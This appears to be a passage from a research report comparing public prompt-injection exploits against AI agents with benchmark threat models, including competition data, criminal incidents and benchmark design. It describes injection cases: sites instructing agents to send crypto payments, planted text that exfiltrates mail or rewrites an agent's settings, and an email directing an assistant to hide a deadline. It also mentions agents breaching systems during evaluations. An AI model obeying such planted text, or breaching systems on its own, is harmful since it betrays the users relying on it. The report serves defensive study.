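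Even with complete records, the success rate depends on whether the organisers count all attempts or only submissions. Participants could see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. A success rate based on a researcher's blog is usually comparable to the second figure at best, since few people describe every failed attempt.

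*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on an earlier and much larger competition, in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded over 62,000 times. The average success rate was 27.1% for indirect injections and 5.7% for direct attacks. These rates can't be shares of all attempts, because 62,000 is only about 3.4% of 1.8 million, so they presumably use a smaller denominator. The gap between the two rates is more useful than either rate alone, and it suggests that vendors have good reason to treat text from outsiders as a serious danger.

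Competitions have their own biases. The mix of successful attacks partly reflects the organisers' choice of products, harms and prizes. Dziemian and colleagues also gave attackers more information than they would normally have, and call their success rates an upper bound for a single exchange with an agent. Participants divided their effort unevenly, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence, as also happens in the exploit record. The researchers found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios, and four of those groups each came from a single participant.

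Vendors also influence competitions, and the public sees only some of the resulting attacks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design the scenarios for the later competition, and AI companies helped sponsor it. Its organisers gave each participating AI company the attacks on its own models and gave the complete data to British and American government institutes. They publicly released 95 attacks that had succeeded against the Qwen model but failed against every closed-source model in the study. Withholding the rest was a responsible way to avoid helping criminals, but anyone who studied only the public examples would get a poor idea of what works on commercial products.

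### Confirmed criminal incidents

A confirmed crime is the best evidence that an attack matters outside a test, but there are few clear cases. One of the strongest is the Cline incident, which reportedly compromised thousands of developer machines. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools to attack AI agents through indirect prompt injection. This is evidence of criminal interest, but it doesn't show how many attacks have succeeded.

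SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* shows how hard it can be to confirm that an attack has had a victim. The security company Zscaler found two malicious websites that targeted AI agents. One posed as a source of programming software and told visiting agents to make a small cryptocurrency payment. When Zscaler tested an agent with a payment tool on 26 models, the agent paid on four of them. The attacker's account had received real payments, but none matched the amount the website requested, so they don't show that the site had fooled anyone's agent.

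Other AI incidents don't involve prompt injection. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* summarises three major cases from the security project OWASP's roundup for the third quarter of 2026. In two, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic caused breaches during evaluations, with no outside attacker directing them. In the third, malware spread through more than 170 software packages in its first wave and used the settings files of AI coding assistants, among other things. A tally of "AI security incidents" would include all three, but the summary doesn't attribute any of them to planted instructions.

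Incidents are more likely to be confirmed when victims notice the harm and investigators can trace it. People tend to notice deleted files, but they may never find out that an assistant copied an email thread. Small thefts can also go unnoticed. A Zscaler researcher told SC Media that the criminals may have asked for only $1–5 to avoid fraud alerts and agents' spending limits. Companies may also prefer not to disclose that someone hijacked their AI agent. The small number of confirmed data thefts is therefore weak evidence that they are rare. Data theft is likely to be underrepresented among confirmed incidents, whereas vendors' rules favour reports of it.

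### Estimating the attacks that no list contains

The overlap between several incomplete lists might be used to estimate the number of missing attacks. Biologists estimate fish populations this way. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks. If 30% do, the first catch probably contained about 30% of the fish in the lake.

The estimated number of attacks is the size of the first list multiplied by the size of the second, divided by the number of attacks on both. Suppose there are 200 attacks and each list contains 60 of them (these numbers are also invented). The lists are independent if an attack on the first is as likely as any other attack to be on the second. In that case, about 18 attacks will appear on both lists, and the formula gives the correct total of 60 × 60 / 18 = 200.

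Lists of attacks are rarely independent, even if nobody copies entries from one to the other. Suppose 100 of the 200 attacks are easy to find, with a 50% chance of appearing on each list, and the other 100 have a 10% chance. Each list will still contain about 60 attacks, but about 26 will appear on both, because the easy ones are more likely to be on both lists. The formula then estimates a total of about 138, nearly a third below the true number. Copying makes the underestimate worse. The AI Incident Database reproduces researchers' posts, so its overlap with their blogs is almost no help in estimating how many attacks are missing from both.

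Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If one list contains mainly reports vendors accepted and the other mainly reports they rejected, few attacks will appear on both. With six in common, the formula would estimate 600 attacks when there are only 200.

Extra lists can help analysts estimate some kinds of dependence, but they can't reveal an attack that has no chance of appearing on any list, such as an injection that works only on a bank's private agent and that the bank never discloses. Analysts would also need to decide when two entries describe the same attack, and the sources count different things. A web scan counts planted instructions, a competition counts successful attempts, and a CVE identifies a flaw in a product. If 50 web pages try to exploit a flaw covered by one CVE, the overlap could be counted as one or 50.

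## What this does to comparisons with benchmark threat models

A benchmark's designers choose its attacks without any vendor triage. They can test an attack even if every vendor would decline a report of it, but their results can't include an attack that doesn't fit their threat model, however often it works on real products. Comparing a benchmark with the exploit record therefore means comparing two sets of attacks that different people selected for different reasons.

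### What the benchmarks assume

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) pairs 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 test cases. In one, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and one review contains an instruction to book an appointment. The test begins after the agent has fetched the reviews, and the attack succeeds if the agent's next step is to call the booking tool. Attacks that aim to steal data succeed only if the agent fetches the data and then sends it to the attacker. All the tools are simulated.

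*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office workspace, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. The agent's actions change the data in these environments, and a program checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved. The benchmark doesn't use a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. It has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, which are paired only within the same environment, giving 629 cases.

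That count depends on the version. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes AgentDojo as having more than 900 combinations. A version in the US government's data catalogue, *agentdojo inspect*, adds tasks where the attacker steals data in bulk and a terminal where the attacker tries to run code, so two papers can both report an AgentDojo score without having run the same test.

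Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) criticized earlier tests in *WASP* for giving attackers too much power. Someone who controls the payment form on a shop's website can collect card numbers without hijacking an agent. They also objected, much as a vendor's triager would, to attacks that only make an agent print a silly phrase. In WASP, the attacker can write issues, posts and comments on copies of GitLab and Reddit but can't alter the rest of the page. The benchmark combines each of 21 attacker goals, such as deleting a project, with two user tasks and two styles of planted text, for 84 cases.

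WASP measures both how often agents begin to follow a planted instruction and how often they complete the attacker's goal. Agents began to follow the instruction in 16–86% of cases but completed the goal in at most 17%. They often fell short because they lost track of the task, which Evtimov and colleagues call "security through incompetence". A triager who applied an impact test would count only the completed attacks. The rate at which agents begin to follow the instruction is a better warning of what may happen as they improve, and agents have improved a great deal since the WASP tests in early 2025.

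*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, February 2026) criticised the older benchmarks for being too easy for defences. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something, so a defence can do well by holding the agent to its first plan. The older benchmarks also contain few helpful instructions in outside text, so a defence can do well by ignoring every instruction it finds there. On a real checkout page, an agent that ignored "please log in first" would fail to complete the purchase. AgentDyn has 60 user tasks that require replanning and 28 attacker goals, combined into 560 test cases.

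In *LivePI* (May 2026), Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban moved the test onto a real machine. They installed OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, and gave it live test accounts for email and chat and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. The 169 cases cover five attack goals, including stealing protected information, changing security controls and running unsafe code. A language model judges the results, and the researchers also check for real effects, such as a sent email.

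Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, is also a benchmark. It has 18 scenarios for agents with general tools, 15 for coding agents and 8 for agents that operate a screen.

| Benchmark | Cases | Where the attacker's text sits | What the agent can use | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | 1,054 | One tool response, such as a review or shared note | Simulated tools | The agent calls the harmful tool and, for theft, sends the data on |
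| AgentDojo | 629 | Emails, files, web pages and similar data | 74 simulated tools | A program finds that the attacker's goal has been met |
| WASP | 84 | Issues, posts and comments | A web browser | The agent completes the goal (a second score counts diversions) |
| AgentDyn | 560 | Places where an outsider could plausibly write | 27–39 simulated tools per setting | The agent completes the goal |
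| Arena | 41 scenarios | One marked slot in an email, file or page | Simulated tools, code projects or a screen | The agent acts and, in most scenarios, its reply hides the fact |
| LivePI | 169 | Group chats, emails, files, code repositories and a public post | A real machine with test accounts | The planted text affects the agent and the goal is met |

The benchmarks differ most in what the attacker knows. In the Arena, the attacker sees the conversation so far and knows which tool call to aim for. In WASP's main test, the attacker knows what the user asked for. AgentDyn's attacker knows nothing about the individual user, because Li and colleagues expect attackers to target many people at once.

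Debenedetti and colleagues measured how much it helps an attacker to know the names of the user and the model. Against GPT-4o, a planted message that named both correctly worked in 47.7% of cases, compared with 45.8% for a message that named neither. When the message got either name wrong, the rate fell to about 23%. GPT-4o is an old model, so these rates are historical, as is InjecAgent's 24% for GPT-4. But the result suggests that attackers who write to strangers have a reason to leave names out.

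Even the broader benchmarks share some limitations. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that all five benchmarks it examined used template attacks that don't vary with what the agent is doing at the time. *INFUSE* (2026) adds an entry point that most designs leave out. Some of its planted text first appears while the agent is working, for example in an error message from a program the agent has just run.

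### Test cases built from disclosed flaws

Researchers can also start from the exploit record and turn published flaws into tests. *AgentXploit* (2026) draws on CVEs and public reports of agent-security issues from 2023 to 2025. A language model narrowed the candidates, and people checked the remaining ones against the vulnerable code, leaving 72 cases in 12 projects. The tool under test receives the vulnerable version of the software without the CVE number or any description of the flaw. It has to find a way to attack the software and prove that the attack works.

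*AgentLens* (2026) tests an automated auditor on 20 CVEs in OpenClaw, counted after merging those with the same root cause. The auditor found 15. Claude Opus 4.6 working alone found none in one run and two in each of two others, which is some evidence that the model had not simply memorised public CVE entries.

These tests measure whether a tool can find a flaw, while AgentDojo and its successors measure whether an agent resists an attack. Many of the flaws may not be prompt injections. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) studied 295 GitHub advisories that mention language-model components and found familiar kinds of software weakness rather than new ones.

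The reporting filter also affects benchmarks built from real cases. A flaw can enter AgentXploit's benchmark only if someone disclosed it, it allows a concrete harm such as data theft, and researchers can still run the vulnerable version. The second condition resembles a vendor's impact test, so an attack that misleads the user may be rejected by the vendor and then excluded from the benchmark for the same reason. The third excludes hosted products such as ChatGPT and Slack AI, because outsiders can't run their old versions. Using real flaws makes each case more realistic, but the mix of cases is no more representative than the record it came from.

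### Eleven exploits coded on the same features

Describing known exploits in the benchmarks' own terms allows a more direct comparison. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) offers a precedent, since it classifies threats by the attacker's position, knowledge and goal and by whether the attack persists. The table below uses similar features for eleven exploits from earlier sections. The coding is original to this report and rests on published accounts, some of them one-sided. The exploits are not a random sample, since all were public and were chosen for variety and sufficient detail. A dash marks an unclear detail.

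| Exploit | Entry point | Attacker's aim | Way out for data | Click or approval | Lasts beyond the session | Changes the agent's settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI | Public channel message | Secret from a private channel | Link in the answer | Click | No | No |
| Comet | Link | Email and calendar data | Attacker's server | Click | No | No |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, fake login button | Spreadsheet | Recent emails | Link behind the button | Click | No | No |
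| ChatGPT memories | Comments on websites | Stored facts about the user | – | – | Yes | No |
| Copilot in Word | Hidden text in a document | Spread to other documents | None needed | – | Yes | No |
| ShadowLeak (ChatGPT) | Email | Mailbox data | Agent's web request | None | No | No |
| Claude code interpreter | Document | Recent conversation | Attacker's Anthropic account | None | No | No |
| Antigravity, false application message | Web page | Write a file | None needed | Approval, unless switched off | No | No |
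| Comment and Control | Pull request title | Agent's access key | Public comment | None | No | No |
| Amazon Q, code execution | File in a stranger's project | Run a program | None needed | None | No | No |
| Kiro | Anything the editor reads | Control of its settings | None needed | None | Probably | Yes |

"None" in the fifth column means the victim only made an ordinary request, such as asking for a summary. As far as the published accounts show, none of the attackers needed to see the victim's conversation, though the Slack attacker needed an account in the same workspace. All eleven attackers therefore seem to have worked with less information than the Arena provides.

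Whether a benchmark could express an exploit depends on how closely the two must match. The next table allows new planted text and new attacker goals, but no new tools, entry points, later sessions or simulated users. "Yes" means the benchmark has the same kind of entry point, goal and exit route. "Other exit" means the agent could steal the data but would have to send it out by a different route. The table omits the Arena because its organisers can simulate almost any tool, so it could express nearly any exploit that fits into a single turn.

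| Exploit | InjecAgent | AgentDojo | WASP | AgentDyn | LivePI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowLeak | Other exit | Other exit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claude code interpreter | Other exit | Other exit | No | Other exit | Other exit |
| Antigravity | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Comment and Control | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon Q | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Kiro | No | No | No | No | Yes |
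| The other five | No | No | No | No | No |
| **Total "Yes"** | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **Total with "Other exit"** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Several of these judgements could go the other way. The "Yes" entries for AgentDyn on ShadowLeak and Comment and Control are right only if its web and GitHub tools can send data out, as such tools usually can. LivePI's "Yes" for Kiro depends on counting the agent's own settings as security controls. The US government's version of AgentDojo could probably express the Amazon Q attack, because it has a terminal. AgentDojo's zero is also a weaker criticism than it seems, because both AgentDojo and InjecAgent came out before any of the eleven exploits became public.

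The five exploits that no benchmark can express all need either a person to click something or an effect that outlasts the session. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge the second limit in AgentDojo, which does not cover users who give the agent several tasks in a row without clearing its memory. It therefore cannot test an instruction to wait for a better moment.

Clicks seem easier to add to a benchmark. It could count an attack as successful once a harmful link appears in the agent's answer, and AgentDojo already includes an attacker goal of sending a phishing link to a colleague. But this would score a link nobody would click the same as a convincing login button. Designers could simulate a user instead, but the results would depend on how gullible they made that user.

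Benchmark designers usually give too little attention to how stolen data leaves a system. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that each step in an attack like ShadowLeak, such as receiving an email, searching the inbox or visiting a web address, can look legitimate on its own. Google and OpenAI responded to such attacks partly by restricting the routes by which data can leave. InjecAgent requires stolen data to leave through a messaging tool, so it could not show whether a restriction on web requests had worked.

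### What a mismatch shows

If a verified exploit doesn't fit a benchmark, the benchmark has a real gap. The Kiro exploit is a clear example, because AWS confirmed and fixed the flaw. AgentDojo can't test this attack because its simulated agents have no settings of their own for an attacker to change. The number of similar reports AWS received or declined affects how many such exploits the public hears about, but not whether this one worked.

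The gap matters when someone uses AgentDojo to judge a defence. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a defence in which the agent chooses its tools before it reads any untrusted text, and it cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. This works well when the user's task only needs tools that read data and the attacker needs one that sends or changes something. But a coding agent usually needs to write files, and if its settings are also in a file, the attacker can use the same tool to change them. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that in 17% of their cases, the tools needed for the user's task are also enough for the attack. The share could be much higher for a code editor, and AgentDojo's score would not show it.

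The Kiro exploit proves that attacks on an agent's own settings belong in a threat model, but a single exploit can't show whether they make up 1% or 30% of what attackers could do.

The reverse inference, that a benchmark scenario is contrived because no public exploit resembles it, is much weaker. In one Arena scenario, a planted email tells an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, and the user misses the deadline. None of the eleven exploits resembles this.

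But a researcher might not have reported such an attack, a triager might have dismissed it as a poor summary, or the vendor might have retrained the model without telling anyone. People do try to influence what AI systems tell their users. In the web scan by Khodayari and colleagues, attempts to promote something far outnumbered attempts to steal data.

An attack's absence from the public record can be weak evidence that it doesn't work. In the first case of the reporting-filter model, which uses invented numbers, an attack that manipulates output had about a 6% chance of entering the record. If 20 such attacks worked on real products, and each entered the record independently, the chance of finding none would be about 29% (0.94^20). A data theft had about a 32% chance of entering the record, so the chance of finding none of 20 would be about one in 2,000 (0.68^20).

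A lack of published reports about an attack can therefore be informative if researchers look for that kind of attack, vendors accept reports of it and somebody usually publishes them. If years of testing on a popular email assistant had produced no published account of a certain kind of theft, that would be some reason to doubt that the theft works on that assistant. For attacks that only mislead the user, nobody knows enough about how reports are filtered to draw that conclusion.

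### Why the record cannot supply weights

Most benchmarks report an average success rate, which depends on how much weight each kind of attack gets. It might seem sensible to base those weights on real exploits. If the record contained five thefts for every case of output manipulation, a benchmark could weight theft five times as heavily.

Suppose planted instructions make model A leak data in 2% of tests and mislead the user in 20%. Model B's rates are 5% and 8%. In the first case of the filter model, the record contained 32 data thefts and six output manipulations, although the two were equally common among working attacks. With weights taken from that record, A averages 4.8% and B averages 5.5%, so A looks safer. With equal weights, which match the true frequencies in this example, A averages 11% and B averages 6.5%. The vendors' triage rules would therefore have affected which model looked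 safer.

Weighting by severity has a different problem, because organisations rate the same flaw differently. EchoLeak was an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that began with an email and needed no click from the user. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5.

Counting every case equally still gives some channels more weight than others. In LivePI, 150 of the 169 cases come from emails, local files and a public web post, because each of these can carry ten styles of planted text for each of five goals. The three group chats have only 15 cases in total, and all 15 succeeded against every model. One likely reason is that the agent's software can pass a group message to the model in a role meant for instructions, an issue that Zhao and colleagues discuss.

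The most resistant model in LivePI had a total attack success rate of 10.7%, or 18 cases. All 15 group-chat attacks must be among those, which leaves three successes in the other 154 cases (about 2%). If the seven entry points were weighted equally, its rate would be at least 43%, because three of them are group chats. Both overall rates are correct, but the 2% is more relevant to a company that keeps its agent out of group chats, and the 15 out of 15 is much more relevant to one that puts its agent in every Slack channel.

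### The objection that benchmarks measure robustness

A benchmark designer could reply that this doesn't matter, because a benchmark is supposed to measure how well an agent resists attack, not how often attacks happen. Dziemian and colleagues say that their results do not represent "real-world attack frequencies".

If an agent fails a plausible test, its developer learns something useful even if no criminal has ever tried the attack. So designers shouldn't drop a test just because the exploit record has no example of the attack.

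But the reply works better for individual results than for the average. An average over 169 cases measures resistance to that particular mix of cases, so buyers who compare two averages are relying on the mix, knowingly or not. A worst-case score is closer to the locksmith's idea. Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes report one such score, which counts a case as broken if any of several planted texts succeeds. This avoids weighting the different wordings, though they still average over the cases.

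Omissions can also distort a benchmark's measure of robustness. Li and colleagues tested nine well-known defences that had performed well on older benchmarks. On AgentDojo, some had attack success rates near zero with almost no loss of usefulness. On AgentDyn, they judged that none was good enough for real use, because some let attacks through and others blocked so much that the agent could hardly do its job. The older scores had measured robustness only in settings where outside text rarely contains instructions the agent should follow.

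*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tests whether model rankings stay the same when the attack surface changes. It runs 13 models through AgentDojo's four environments and applies the same scoring rules to two attack surfaces. Buyers can use this comparison, which needs no data on real attacks, to see whether a claim that one model is safer than another holds across both surfaces or only on one.

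### What benchmark authors and vendors could change

Benchmark authors who use real exploits could record whether anyone reported each one to the vendor, what the vendor decided and why, whether it later reversed that decision, and whether the attack still works. They should also record who supplied the information, since many closures are known only from the researcher's side. Readers could then see, for example, that 90% of a benchmark's cases came from accepted reports. A blank entry would also distinguish an exploit that nobody reported from one whose outcome is unknown.

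The authors could then add declined reports. A triager's decision that an attack is out of scope reflects the programme's rules and is little evidence of whether the attack works. Someone would still have to reproduce each attack, because some declined reports are wrong. To avoid publishing the text of unfixed attacks, the authors could run these tests on request, as Dziemian and colleagues offer to do with their full benchmark.

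Hosted products need another method. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which the security company Gray Swan collected 85 real sessions with coding and personal agents. It replayed each one to the model under test, with an attack inserted at a point that any outsider could reach. A vendor could turn a report into a similar replay before changing the product. However, a model may behave oddly when continuing another model's session, and each attack in this test had to succeed within a single turn. Such replays would also miss the memory attacks.

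Testing several weightings would take almost no work. An author could publish three averages, with equal weight per case, per entry point and per attacker goal, and state the weights at which a ranking changes. In the example of models A and B, A is safer only if data theft has more than 80% of the weight. A bank might give data theft that much weight, but a company whose staff rely on an assistant's summaries might not. If one model is safer under every reasonable weighting, readers don't need to agree on the weights.

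*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that security claims also state the versions of the model and the surrounding software, the agent's permissions, and exactly which sources the system trusts. Vendors and database maintainers could record the same facts about real flaws. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* found that GitHub's advisories have no structured field for recording that a flaw depends on a model's behaviour, so researchers have to search for keywords and guess.

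The most valuable data would have to come from vendors. Each year, they could publish a table of how many prompt-injection reports they received and accepted, broken down by entry point and consequence, without describing any attack. A small vendor could combine categories so that nobody could identify an individual report. Vendors may fear that a high rejection rate would make them look careless, but a count of distinct flaws would help readers see how much of that rate came from duplicates.

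Even complete triage data would leave out the attacks that a vendor's rules discourage researchers from reporting. Researchers could fill part of this gap by recording the working attacks they chose not to report. A vendor could also agree to an audit in which benchmark authors submit a sample of attacks they know work and count how many its triagers accept. This would take some of the vendor's triage time, but it would measure how its triagers treat each kind of attack without depending on who usually decides to report.
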